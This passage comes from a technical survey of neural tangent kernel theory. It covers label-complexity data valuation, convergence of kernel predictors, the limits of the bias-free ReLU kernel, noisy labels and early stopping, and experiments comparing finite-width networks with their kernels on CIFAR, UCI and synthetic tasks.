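Label complexity can also measure how much a single example adds. Ki, Choi and Chung (2023), in *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model*, defined an example's complexity-gap score as the drop in label complexity when it is removed from the training set. By the update formula, this drop is r²/s, so the matrix inversion that gives all the leave-one-out errors also gives all n scores. This takes on the order of n³ operations, whereas inverting a separate matrix for each example would take on the order of n⁴. An example with a high score is mislabelled or unusual for its class, such as the middle of the three inputs on the circle when its label differs from its neighbours'.

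The score also reflects how hard an example is to learn. In the kernel regime, the errors y_i − u_i(k) on an example sum to c_i/η over all training steps, where c_i is the example's coefficient in the kernel regression predictor. Examples that the network fits slowly have large coefficients and tend to have high scores. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.53 with an existing score that requires training many models, each without some of the examples. When Ki and colleagues used H^∞ instead of its inverse, which avoids inverting the matrix, the correlation fell to 0.24. This version of the score depends only on the predictions after the first training step.

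Ki and colleagues used the score to shrink training sets. On CIFAR-10, discarding the 40% of examples with the lowest scores reduced test accuracy by less than 1%. This fits the theory, because the label of a low-scoring example is already predictable from the other examples.

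## Whether the learned function reaches the target

Training an infinitely wide network on n examples ends at the kernel regression predictor f_n. The labels come from a fixed target function f*, perhaps with random noise added. If there is no noise and f* has a finite kernel norm, f_n approaches f* as n grows. However, the kernel h of *Fine-Grained Analysis* gives some very simple functions an infinite norm, and f_n never approaches those. If the labels are noisy, a predictor that fits all of them can have an error that stays above zero however many examples it has.

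### Labels without noise

The kernel norm comes from an inner product between functions. The inner product of any function f with the kernel function at x_i, which takes the value h(x_iᵀx) at x, equals f(x_i). The predictor f_n is a weighted sum of the kernel functions at the n training inputs, and it agrees with f* at each of them. The difference f* − f_n is zero at every training input, so it is at right angles to all n kernel functions. This makes f_n the projection of f* onto their span, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

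‖f*‖² = ‖f_n‖² + ‖f* − f_n‖².

The label complexity ‖f_n‖² never decreases as the training set grows and never exceeds ‖f*‖², so the distance from f_n to f* never increases.

To see that the error goes to zero, take a test input x and let s(x) be the leftover variance there, as in the formula for adding an example. The error at x is the inner product of f* − f_n with the part of x's kernel function that lies outside the span, and the squared norm of that part is s(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

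|f*(x) − f_n(x)| ≤ √s(x) ‖f*‖.

If the nearest training input is at a small angle θ from x, then s(x) is at most about θ/π, so the predictor converges to the target everywhere as the inputs fill the sphere. With n evenly spaced inputs on the circle, no point is farther than π/n from an input, so the error is at most about ‖f*‖/√n. The linear target cos φ has norm 2, so its error with 10,000 examples is at most about 0.02.

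This bound weakens quickly as the input dimension d grows, because the distance to the nearest input shrinks only like n^(−1/(d−1)). For d = 11, going from one example to a million only halves n^(−1/(2(d−1))), the factor that controls the bound. The argument that adds examples one at a time gives a much better bound on the average error. The mean squared error, averaged over training set sizes up to n, is at most ‖f*‖²/(2n) in any dimension.

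Ju and colleagues proved a rate of nearly n^(−1/2) for the linearized network when the target is an average of kernel functions over the sphere with bounded weights. If the target is a single kernel function, the guaranteed rate slows to nearly n^(−1/(2(d−1))). Both rates require the width to grow much faster than n, and growth slightly faster than n^(4d−1) is enough for the first.

### Functions the 2019 kernel cannot learn

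Since arccos(−t) = π − arccos t, the kernel function satisfies

h(t) − h(−t) = t/2.

Every learned function is a sum f(x) = Σ_j c_j h(x_jᵀx), so

f(x) − f(−x) = ½ (Σ_j c_j x_j)ᵀx.

The right side is linear in x, so every learned function is a linear function plus an even function (one with the same value at x and −x).

The target cos 3φ on the circle changes sign between opposite points and has no linear part, so its product with any linear or even function averages to zero over the circle. A learned function f is a sum of such functions, so its mean squared error is 1/2, the mean square of cos 3φ, plus the mean square of f. Predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1/2, and any other learned function does worse, whatever the training set.

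For a large odd number of evenly spaced inputs, the error is about 2/3. Here f_n has no linear part, so it takes the value cos 3φ_i both at the training input x_i and at the opposite point, where the target is −cos 3φ_i. The opposite points lie midway between neighbouring training inputs, so f_n goes from the target at each input to the negative of the target at the next midpoint.

In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) trained a network of 2,000 neurons without biases on 51 points from cos 3φ. They kept the first-layer weights at their random values and trained the output weights. The network fitted all the points but interpolated poorly between them. They also trained the first layer of a 4,000-neuron network on 1,001 points, and 1,800 steps did not significantly reduce the error for odd frequencies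 of 3 and above.

Training outside the kernel regime would not remove this limitation, because a two-layer ReLU network without biases computes a linear function plus an even one for any choice of weights. This follows from the identity max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) = z. Basri and colleagues proved it using spherical harmonics.

Ju and colleagues proved that the kernel's eigenvalues for degrees 0, 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on are nonzero, so all even powers of βᵀx are learnable, but the odd powers from 3 upwards are not. In their experiment with 50 examples and a target made of frequencies 3, 5, 7 and 9, the linearized network always had a larger test error than a predictor that outputs zero.

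They also state that the distance from such an odd power to the learnable functions equals the size of the power itself. That is true of cos 3φ but not of powers. For example,

cos³φ = ¾ cos φ + ¼ cos 3φ,

and the kernel can learn the first term, which holds 90% of the mean square. For the cube of a coordinate on a high-dimensional sphere, the learnable share is close to 60%.

### Biases and depth

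Adding a bias to each neuron removes the obstruction. A bias is equivalent to an extra input coordinate that always equals the same constant. The extended inputs occupy only a slice of a larger sphere, and the slice never contains both a point and its opposite. The symmetry still holds on the larger sphere, but it no longer restricts the function on the slice. With u = βᵀx, for instance,

u³ = [(u + 1)⁴ − (u − 1)⁴]/8 − u,

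so even powers of u + 1 and u − 1, together with a linear term, produce a cube.

Basri and colleagues computed the eigenvalues on the circle for inputs rescaled to length 1 after adding the extra coordinate, with biases that start at zero. The eigenvalue for frequency 3 rises from zero to 0.0056, compared with 0.113 for frequency 1, so a network learns cos 3φ about 20 times more slowly than cos φ. For high frequencies k, odd or even, the predicted learning time grows like k², and in their networks with biases it grew like k^1.94.

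*On the Generalization Power of the Overfitted Three-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Model* (2022) proves that the learnable functions of a network with two hidden layers and no biases include all polynomials. The second layer applies the ReLU to functions that have a linear and an even part, and the result can have nonlinear odd parts.

### Fitting noisy labels

Now let y_i = f*(x_i) + ξ_i, where the noise terms ξ_i are independent with mean zero and variance σ². The predictor depends linearly on the labels, so it is the projection of f* plus the kernel regression fit to the noise alone. Because the noise has mean zero, the expected squared error is the squared error of the projection plus the expected squared error from the noise fit. The first term goes to zero for a target with finite kernel norm, so for such a target the total error goes to zero exactly when the second term does.

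On the circle, the learned function does not reach the target. The kernel function has a sharp peak at t = 1, which makes the fit between close neighbouring points almost a straight line. The fit to the noise also takes nearly the same value at opposite points, so each ξ_i appears twice around the circle. At a fraction w of the way between neighbouring points with noise ξ and ξ′, the fit to the noise is about (1 − w)ξ + wξ′, with variance ((1 − w)² + w²)σ², which averages to 2σ²/3 over w. As n grows, the fit to the noise oscillates faster, but this average variance stays the same.

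Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, derived an exact formula for this error with evenly spaced inputs. The formula gives the same limit of 2σ²/3 for h with odd n. Their theorems concern kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, such as the Gaussian and Laplace kernels, on grids in any fixed dimension. Fitting every label leaves a constant error even if we adjust the kernel's width to the data.

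Adjusting the kernel's width cannot help because a kernel that is wide compared with the spacing of the inputs spreads the noise, while a very narrow one turns the predictor into spikes that miss the target between the inputs. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, had proved the same for the Laplace kernel with random inputs in any fixed odd dimension. Their proof handles these two cases separately, and together the cases cover every width.

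*Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly* (Li, Zhang and Lin, 2023) compared the NTK predictor on the sphere with kernel ridge regression. A ridge penalty λ restricts the fit to eigenfunctions whose operator eigenvalue is above about λ/n, and each fitted eigenfunction adds about σ²/n to the error from noise. The paper showed that this estimate stays accurate until almost n eigenfunctions are fitted. Because lowering λ can only increase the error from noise, the expected error without a penalty is at least a constant times σ²n^(−ε) for every ε > 0 and large enough n. Wide networks converge uniformly to their kernel predictors, so the bound also applies to a wide enough network after unlimited training.

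Their bound allows the error to fall like 1/log n, so it does not show that the error stays above a fixed level. *Regularization Matters* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) states the stronger result that, for the kernel h with uniform inputs on the sphere, the error of the predictor that fits every label stays above a positive constant. Li and colleagues do not cite this theorem, and they describe earlier lower bounds for the NTK as limited to one-dimensional grids. On the circle, the value 2σ²/3 supports the stronger result.

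### Stopping early or adding a penalty

A ridge penalty trades two errors against each other. It shrinks the fit to the target, which adds at most about (λ/4n)‖f*‖² to the squared error. It also limits the number of fitted eigenfunctions to order (n/λ)^((d−1)/d), because the i-th operator eigenvalue falls like i^(−d/(d−1)). The noise then adds about σ²/n for each of them. The two errors balance when λ is of order n^((d−1)/(2d−1)), and the squared error is then of order

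n^(−d/(2d−1)).

Hu and colleagues proved this rate for h. It is minimax optimal, meaning no method has a faster rate for the worst target of bounded kernel norm. The rate is n^(−2/3) on the circle and approaches n^(−1/2) as the dimension grows.

The table applies this to evenly spaced inputs on the circle, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and any target with a kernel norm of 2. The last column gives approximate upper bounds for the best λ.

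| Examples n | Error from noise, every label fitted | Best λ | Total squared error with that λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.019 |
| 10,001 | 0.17 | 2.1 | 0.0007 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.17 | 9.9 | 0.00003 |

Stopping gradient flow early, at time T, acts roughly like a penalty of 1/T because it leaves the components with matrix eigenvalues below 1/T mostly unfitted. Hu and colleagues proved that a suitable stopping time, which depends on the data, gives kernel regression the same rate of n^(−d/(2d−1)).

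For a finite two-layer network, they proved that the error stays above a constant if training lasts fewer than about 1/(nη) steps or more than about log n/(ηλ0), where η is the learning rate. The test-error theorem in *Fine-Grained Analysis* requires a number of steps of the same order as this upper limit. Training that long is harmless without noise, but with noisy labels it is long enough for the network to fit the noise.

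Hu and colleagues also proved that, without a stopping rule, a penalty on the squared size of the weights keeps a wide network close to kernel ridge regression, and that the network then reaches the optimal rate.

Yang and Li (2024), in *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that a wide two-layer network trained with a constant learning rate and early stopping has the same rate as kernel regression with early stopping. They also characterized the stopping time. Lai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Ability of Wide Residual Networks*, proved that early stopping also gives the optimal rate for wide residual networks, whose layers add their output to their input. They found that these networks, too, generalize poorly if trained until they fit the noise.

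For smoother targets, the predictor with early stopping converges in kernel norm, a stronger sense that implies convergence at every input. *Nonparametric Regression with Shallow Overparameterized Neural Networks Trained by GD* (2021) adapts an earlier theorem on early stopping to the NTK. For a target of smoothness r > 1/2, training with step size 1 stops after n^(1/(2r+2)) steps, rounded up. The expected squared distance from the target in kernel norm is then at most of order n^(−(2r−1)/(2r+2)). For r = 1 and 10,000 examples, training stops after 10 steps, and the bound on the squared distance is of order 0.1. Without early stopping, the kernel norm of the predictor cannot converge, because fitting the noise adds at least 2nσ² to its expected square.

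When Basri and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits with half the labels changed at random, its accuracy on correctly labelled test images depended on when training stopped. Accuracy rose sharply at first, then fell as the network memorized the wrong labels.

### Average-case learning curves

The rates above are for the worst-case target. In 2020, Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan used methods from statistical physics to estimate the average error for a given target, kernel and number of examples. *The Eigenlearning Framework* gives a simpler derivation of the same estimates.

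Let μ_i be the eigenvalues of the kernel's integral operator and v_i the component of the target along the i-th eigenfunction. First find the number τ for which

Σ_i μ_i/(μ_i + τ) = n.

Each term ℓ_i = μ_i/(μ_i + τ) is the share of eigenfunction i that the predictor learns on average. The shares always add up to n, so each new example adds one unit of learning, which the eigenfunctions divide among themselves. The predicted squared distance between f_n and f* is

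(Σ_i (1 − ℓ_i)² v_i² + σ²)/(1 − Σ_i ℓ_i²/n) − σ².

Suppose that the eigenvalues fall like i^(−d/(d−1)), as they do for h on the sphere. Then τ falls at the same rate in n. A target made of a few fixed eigenfunctions has 1 − ℓ_i ≈ τ/μ_i, so without noise its squared error falls like τ², or

n^(−2d/(d−1)).

On the circle the error scales as n^(−4), so doubling the training set divides it by 16. In high dimensions the exponent approaches −2, once n is large enough for the power law to describe the relevant eigenvalues.

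With noise, Σ_i ℓ_i²/n tends to 1/d, and the formula predicts a permanent error of σ²/(d − 1), which is about 0.11σ² for d = 10 and 0.01σ² for d = 100. Beaglehole and colleagues mention the term "tempered overfitting" for this kind of error, which neither vanishes nor grows without limit.

For the circle, the formula gives σ², whereas the straight-line calculation gives 2σ²/3. The formula's derivation treats the values of the eigenfunctions at a random input as independent and normally distributed, which poorly describes sines and cosines of a single angle. The formula still gives the correct power of n for the circle.

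### When the dimension grows with the training set

The permanent error shrinks with d, which suggests that fitting noise does little harm in high dimensions. For h, this is because H^∞ is close to the matrix of the linear kernel t/4 plus I/4 when n is well above d and well below d². This is also why λ0 stays near 1/4 in that range. The predictor is then close to linear ridge regression, except that it fits each noisy label with a narrow spike at that input, which has almost no effect on the prediction elsewhere.

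Beaglehole and colleagues built a kernel for data on the circle by adding a narrow spike to the Laplace kernel. Their predictor fitted every label and still resembled the predictor with a ridge penalty.

The table shows what the learning-curve formula predicts for h with uniform inputs in d = 1,000 dimensions.

| Examples n | Error from noise, as a share of σ² |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17% |
| 30,000 | 6% |
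| 500,000 | 30% |
| 50,000,000 | 1% |

The error from noise is large when n is close to the number of eigenfunctions of some degree, because the predictor then learns them only partly and fits much of the noise with them. There are 1,000 linear eigenfunctions and about 500,000 of degree 2. The kernel's degree-3 eigenvalues are zero, so the error from noise next becomes large at around d⁴/24, or 40 billion, examples.

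The review *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes how the error of kernel regression on noisy labels behaves when n grows like d^γ. If γ is a whole number, the error does not vanish. For other values of γ, it vanishes unless the target is too rough, but the rate is optimal only up to a certain smoothness. For smoother targets, a method that does not fit every label converges faster.

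The example with d = 1,000 shows why smoothness in the target can be a disadvantage. At 250,000 examples, the formula gives an error from noise of about 19% of σ². If the target is linear, ordinary linear regression estimates only 1,000 coefficients, and its error is about 0.4% of σ². The kernel predictor uses many of its examples to fit degree-2 functions, which a linear target does not contain. For a rough target, whose degree-2 part is large and still mostly unlearned, the error from that part can exceed the error from noise, so fitting every label adds relatively little to the total error.

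## What trained networks of finite width do as data increases

Networks used in practice are far narrower than the convergence theorems require, so researchers need experiments to find out whether they behave like their kernels. In most experiments, the NTK does well on small training sets, but the networks improve faster as the training set grows.

### Exact kernels and networks on CIFAR-10

*On Exact Computation* gave the first efficient algorithm for the exact NTK of a convolutional network with pooling. Arora and colleagues ran it on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The best kernel came from an 11-layer network with global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image before the output. It classified 77.43% of the test images correctly, about ten points more than any earlier fixed kernel. The best trained network of finite width, with six layers and pooling, reached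 83.75%.

| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The kernels outperformed the shallowest networks, and without pooling they outperformed networks of up to six layers. Adding further layers improved the networks much more than the kernels.

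Each network and its kernel had the same architecture, loss and data, and neither used data augmentation, batch normalization, dropout or weight decay, so none of these can explain the gap. But each network both had 1,024 channels per layer instead of infinitely many and was trained with large random steps instead of gradient flow. Arora and colleagues also reported the best of three learning rates, which slightly favours the networks.

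They then computed the same kernels from only 2,000 training images, changing nothing else. The accuracy of the 11-layer kernel with pooling fell to 51.92%, so 25 times as much data cut its error from 48.1% to 22.6%. If the error follows a power law between these two points, it falls as n^(−0.235).

The earlier test on airplanes and cars compared exact kernels with kernels sampled from random networks of 128 channels. Neither kernel requires training a network, so the test isolates the effect of random initialization. With pooling, the sampled kernel did little better than guessing at 11 layers, but at 21 layers it reached 90.65% accuracy, against 95.70% for the exact kernel. The accuracy lost by sampling therefore varies a lot with the architecture.

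Given these results, a finite network's advantage probably arises during training rather than from its initial kernel, which is a noisy approximation of the exact one. The evidence is indirect because the trained networks had eight times as many channels as the networks used to sample the kernels.

### Small training sets

Computing a kernel matrix for n training examples takes time proportional to n², and inverting it can take time proportional to n³, so kernels need the least computation on small datasets. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, tested whether kernels are also more accurate on small datasets.

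The first test used 90 classification datasets from the public UCI repository, each with between 10 and 5,000 examples and with a median size of 583. The NTK served as the kernel of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes using the boundary with the widest margin between them.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| NTK | 81.95% |
| Random forest | 81.56% |
| Gaussian kernel | 81.03% |
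| Network, width 512, NTK scaling | 81.02% |
| Network, width 512, standard scaling | 80.88% |

The NTK beat the network with NTK scaling on 52 datasets and lost on 25, but the margins were small. The two were within five points of each other on every dataset, whereas random forests sometimes differed from both by as much as 20. The network was therefore close to its kernel at a width of only 512. This comparison used support vector machines, so it does not test the equivalence theorem of Arora and colleagues, which concerns kernel regression. The methods were also tuned differently, with 105 combinations of settings for the kernel and about 20 for each kind of network.

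The second test compared a 14-layer convolutional NTK with ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer network, on random subsets of CIFAR-10. Each accuracy is an average over 20 subsets.

| Training images | ResNet-34 | Kernel | Kernel's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.59% | 15.33% | 0.74 |
| 40 | 19.52% | 21.34% | 1.82 |
| 160 | 28.30% | 30.48% | 2.18 |
| 320 | 33.15% | 36.57% | 3.42 |
| 640 | 41.66% | 42.63% | 0.97 |
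| 1,280 | 49.14% | 48.86% | −0.28 |

The kernel's lead over ResNet-34 grew as the training set increased to 320 images and was gone at 1,280. The kernel and the network had different architectures here, so the table compares two practical methods and gives little evidence about finite versus infinite width. The comparison also slightly favours the network, because Arora and colleagues reported ResNet-34's best test accuracy over all epochs. They suspect that the kernel does better on small datasets because it has no random initialization, which makes its predictions less variable.

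In the third test, Arora and colleagues passed VOC07 images through a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and classified the resulting features with 20 to 160 examples per class. Replacing the usual linear classifier with an NTK raised average precision by about one point on features from the last block of layers. The gain was larger on features from a middle block, for example from 21.5 to 25.1 with 100 examples.

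### How fast the test error falls

Which of two models has the lower test error can depend on the dataset size, so Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) compared whole learning curves in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They fitted the test error with a power law n^(−β), where a larger β means the error falls faster as n grows.

Their main task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a synthetic dataset that resembles CIFAR-10 and is large enough for long learning curves. They trained a small convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer and two kernel models, one with the infinite-width NTK and one with the network's own kernel at initialization. All three used the same optimizer, squared loss and early stopping, and the NTK scaling ensured that they would coincide at infinite width.

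| Model | Exponent β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | about 10 times |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | about 26 times |
| Kernel at initialization | 0.185 | about 42 times |

With these exponents, a thousandfold increase in data reduces the network's error by a factor about 1.9 times as large as the factor for the infinite-width kernel. Because the ratio between the two errors keeps growing with more data, multiplying the kernel's error by a constant cannot account for the difference.

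Vyas and colleagues checked whether the gap depends on the details of training.

| Change | Network's β | Infinite-width kernel's β |
|---|---|---|
| 16 channels | 0.276 | 0.213 |
| 1,024 channels | 0.279 | 0.213 |
| Learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 | 0.213 |
| Learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 | 0.213 |
| Full-batch gradient descent | 0.294 | 0.213 |
| No momentum | 0.310 | 0.213 |
| No early stopping | 0.292 | 0.219 |

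The network outperformed the kernel every time. The lower learning rate brought the network closer to the kernel, as expected, since the theory assumes small steps.

Since the three models coincide at infinite width, the network's advantage must eventually disappear as it widens. Vyas and colleagues saw this begin with a fixed set of 4,000 training images. As width increased, the error of the kernel at initialization fell steadily toward the infinite-width error. The trained network's error fell at first, then rose toward the same value from below. The network's decline was clearer on a second task, telling odd from even house numbers with 1,000 images, where they could test widths up to 4,096 channels. On both tasks, the trained network did best at an intermediate width.

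Exponents fitted to two image tasks may not hold on other tasks, and Vyas and colleagues claim only that such settings exist. Zhao also notes that a scaling law can summarize behaviour without fully explaining it.

### When random initialization starts to matter

A network can also do worse than its infinite-width kernel. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) looked for the training set size at which this happens. The inputs were uniform on a sphere, and the target was a polynomial in the input's component along one direction, chosen to be an eigenfunction of the kernel. For each setting they trained 400 ReLU networks, one for every pairing of 20 training sets with 20 initializations.

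The experiments subtract each network's initial output and vary the output multiplier. At a fixed width, a large multiplier keeps the network in the kernel regime, while a small one makes the weights move farther, so the network learns features. The equivalence theorem also uses a small multiplier, but it requires the network to be wide enough that the weights barely move.

For this task, the infinite-width kernel's squared error falls like n^(−2). A finite network in the kernel regime has an extra error because its kernel depends on the random draw of the weights. The kernel's variance over initializations is of order 1/m, and so is the extra error. The two errors are equal when n^(−2) is about 1/m, that is, at

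n ≈ √m.

At a width of 1,000, this is only about 32 examples, ignoring constants. Atanasov and colleagues confirmed the scaling by finding, for each width, the n at which averaging the predictions of 20 networks removed half of the test error. In the kernel regime, the width must therefore grow like n² to keep the error close to its infinite-width value, reaching about 10⁸ for 10,000 examples.

If the infinite-width error falls like n^(−β), where β depends on the task, the crossover for a network of width m comes at about m^(1/β) examples. Real tasks usually have β well below 2. For β = 1/2, the crossover comes at about m² examples, or a million for a width of 1,000.

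This helps to reconcile the two studies. On the images Vyas and colleagues used, error falls slowly as n grows, so the variance from initialization probably stays small by comparison, and the benefit of learning features dominates. On the noise-free polynomials, the infinite-width error soon becomes so small that the variance dominates. Networks with a small multiplier beat the infinite-width kernel on these polynomials at intermediate n, but they also fell behind it once n was large enough.

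Feature learning moved the crossover to larger n and lowered the final error. Averaging over initializations also helped, especially in the kernel regime. Averaging the networks' trained kernels and running one kernel regression worked better than averaging their predictions. The same pattern held in part for wide residual networks on CIFAR, where those that learned features outperformed those in the kernel regime, which gained more from averaging.

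### How the kernel matrix adapts

A tiny linear network shows how training can improve a kernel. Let f(x) = a wᵀx, with one output weight a and one vector w, both trained. The gradient with respect to w is ax, and the gradient with respect to a is wᵀx, so the kernel is

a² xᵀx′ + (wᵀx)(wᵀx′).

Once the network fits the labels, wᵀx_i equals y_i/a on every training input. If K is the matrix of inner products between the training inputs, the kernel matrix at the end of training is

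a²K + yyᵀ/a².

The second term, which training added to the kernel, has a single nonzero eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector is the label vector y.

The size of a determines whether this matters. Suppose the labels are βᵀx with ‖β‖ = 1. Gradient flow keeps a² − ‖w‖² constant, so a network that starts with a = 10 and w = 0 ends with a² very close to 100. The matrix is then about 100K + yyᵀ/100, and the network is in the kernel regime because the new term has only 1/10,000 the weight of the first. If a and w both start near zero, a² ends near 1 and the matrix is about K + yyᵀ. For inputs that vary equally in all directions, this makes the eigenvalue along y about twice as large as the others.

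Atanasov and colleagues describe the same process in nonlinear networks with small initial weights. The kernel first picks up a component along yyᵀ and then grows mainly in scale. They found that the alignment between the final kernel and the target on test inputs rose with both the number of examples and the strength of feature learning.

The final kernel also accounts for the trained network's accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues found that kernel regression with this kernel reproduced the networks' learning curves, whether or not the kernel had changed much. Vyas and colleagues found the same on images. This is only a limited explanation, because one has to train the network to obtain the kernel. The label-complexity bound on test error does not apply to the final kernel, because the bound requires a kernel chosen without looking at the labels.

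Vyas and colleagues then trained networks on between 1,000 and about a million images, extracted the final kernel from each, and fitted each kernel to 500 images. The test error kept falling as the number of images used to train the network grew. They also froze the kernels learned from 16,000 and 64,000 images and measured how each improved with more data. The learning-curve exponents were 0.103 and 0.097, compared with 0.307 for the network. A network's learning curve therefore reflects a kernel that keeps improving as n grows, and no frozen kernel in their tests reproduced it.

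Vyas and colleagues also followed the kernel during training on 64,000 images. For about the first 140 batches, roughly half an epoch, the kernel's quality hardly changed, and the network behaved like its initial kernel. After that, the kernel's test error fell along a nearly straight line on a log-log plot until the network had fitted more than 95% of its training images. Earlier studies had reported that the kernel changes quickly for a few epochs and then slows down. Vyas and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the plot.

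The kernel can keep changing after the network fits its training set. In grokking, a network reaches low training error early but starts to generalize only much later. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) connects this delay to a slow move out of the kernel regime, driven by weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. It predicts that features develop over on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay, or about 10,000 steps for η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1. If λ is too large, the features fail to grow or the network fails to fit its training data.

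### A target that no fixed kernel learns quickly

Experiments compare a network with its own NTK, and some other kernel might do better. For certain target functions, however, every fixed kernel provably needs far more data than a network.

Let the input be d independent standard normal numbers. Pick four coordinates, labelled 1 to 4 here, and let the target be

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄.

The learner does not know which four coordinates matter. For d = 100 there are 3,921,225 ways to choose them.

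With any kernel fixed in advance, the predictor after n examples is a weighted sum of n functions, one for each training input. These functions depend on the inputs but not on the labels, so they are the same for every choice of coordinates. The four-way products for different choices are orthogonal, and each has mean square 1. By Bessel's inequality, the shares of these products that an n-dimensional space can capture add up to at most n, so the average share over the 3,921,225 choices is at most n/3,921,225.

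With 40,000 examples, the kernel predictor captures on average at most 1% of the four-way product. Even if it learned the two pairwise products perfectly, its mean squared error averaged over the choices would be at least 0.70, compared with the target's mean square of 3. To learn every such target exactly, it would need about 3.9 million examples, a number that grows like d⁴.

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi proved in 2022 that a two-layer ReLU network can learn a polynomial of degree p that depends on r directions from about d²r + dr^p examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here r = p = 4, which gives about 66,000 examples. The theorem requires the matrix of the target's average second derivatives to have rank r, and the two pairwise products guarantee this. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) cites this work as one of several showing that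 networks can do better by learning features than by training lazily.

The network gains its advantage in the first gradient step. Once the constant and linear parts of the labels have been removed, that step pushes a neuron with weight vector w roughly along Mw, where M is the matrix of average second derivatives. The entries of M are zero except those that pair two of the four relevant coordinates, so every neuron turns towards those coordinates. For a random w of length 1, the push has length about √(r/d), while the noise from averaging over n examples has length about √(d/n). The push is larger than the noise when n exceeds about d²/r. The output weights can then fit the function, which depends on only four variables.

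The proof uses a training procedure designed for it, which takes one large step on the first layer and then trains the output layer. It shows that gradient descent can exploit such structure, but not how much an ordinary training run will gain from doing so.

### Tests at practical widths

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested whether networks of practical size have the properties that make the kernel regime useful, including fast training with second-order methods. One such method, natural gradient descent, rescales each step so that, in the kernel regime, all components of the error shrink at the same rate. It is guaranteed to converge if the smallest eigenvalue λ of the initial kernel matrix is positive and the matrix of gradients changes by no more than √λ/6 anywhere within the distance the weights may travel.

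The first condition was easy to meet. For a two-layer ReLU network with 16 training examples, the smallest eigenvalue rose sharply at a width of about 500. The second condition failed at every width up to 10 million. It also failed for deeper networks, and by many orders of magnitude for a 10-layer wide residual network on 400 CIFAR-10 images. Adding training images made that network's gradients even less stable.

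The failure of the two-layer network does not contradict the theory. In this setting, the guarantee for natural gradient descent requires a width of order n⁴/(λ0⁴δ³). Since λ0 is at most 1/2, that is at least a billion for 16 examples and δ = 0.1, before constants. The condition that Wenger and colleagues tested is also sufficient but not necessary, and they tested it at weights chosen in random directions. Training might pass through weights where it holds. Still, the result means that nobody can rely on this guarantee for a network of ordinary size.

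Wenger and colleagues reached similar conclusions about two other uses of the theory, estimating a network's uncertainty and predicting how much it forgets when it learns one task after another. In an illustration with a three-layer network of width 128, the infinite-width model's predictions were very different from the finite network's, and making the network ten times wider barely improved the match. They limit their claims to current architectures with the NTK scaling and do not rule out that much wider networks follow the kernel.

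In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) compared the predictions of trained networks with those of NTK regression. They drew labels for 1,000 inputs in 15 dimensions from a Gaussian process whose covariance was an NTK, and trained on two thirds of them. On the rest, kernel regression with the matching NTK had a root-mean-square error of 0.063. Networks of width 10,000 had errors of 0.207 with one hidden layer and 0.192 with two, a drop of about 7%. Adding the second layer barely changed the kernels' errors or raised them slightly.

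Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence theorem does not hold well in practice, but their results could have other explanations. The labels came from an NTK, so the kernel had the best possible prior knowledge of the target, and any departure from it should reduce accuracy. The networks trained for a fixed 3,000 or 6,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.002, which may leave components with small eigenvalues unfitted. Even at this width, part of a random initial output would also remain in the predictions at new inputs. Training longer and subtracting the initial output would separate these effects from a failure of the theory.

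The scaling of the weights also matters. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, note that practitioners rarely use the NTK scaling because networks trained with it generalize poorly, a problem they also encountered. Vyas and colleagues and Wenger and colleagues all use that scaling in their experiments, and it is the most favourable to the theory. Networks with the usual scaling could be even farther from the kernel regime.

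### Where kernel predictions remain useful

The kernel still predicts the network's behavior well early in training. Hu and colleagues proved that, for certain data, a wide network first behaves like a linear model, and Vyas and colleagues found a similar half-epoch phase on images. The NTK also performs well on its own on small datasets, such as the UCI and CIFAR-10 subsets.

The kernel is a natural fit for fine-tuning, in which a finite-width network already trained on one task trains further on another. The weights start from useful values and may not have to move far. The gradients at those values also reflect the features learned on the first task, which favors computing the kernel at the pretrained weights instead of at a random initialization. The VOC07 results are consistent with this, although in those experiments the network's features stayed fixed and the kernel was applied on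 top of them. Vyas and colleagues froze kernels after training on 16,000 or 64,000 images of the same task, and these kernels still gained much less from additional data than the network did. A fixed kernel therefore probably works best when the new dataset is small.

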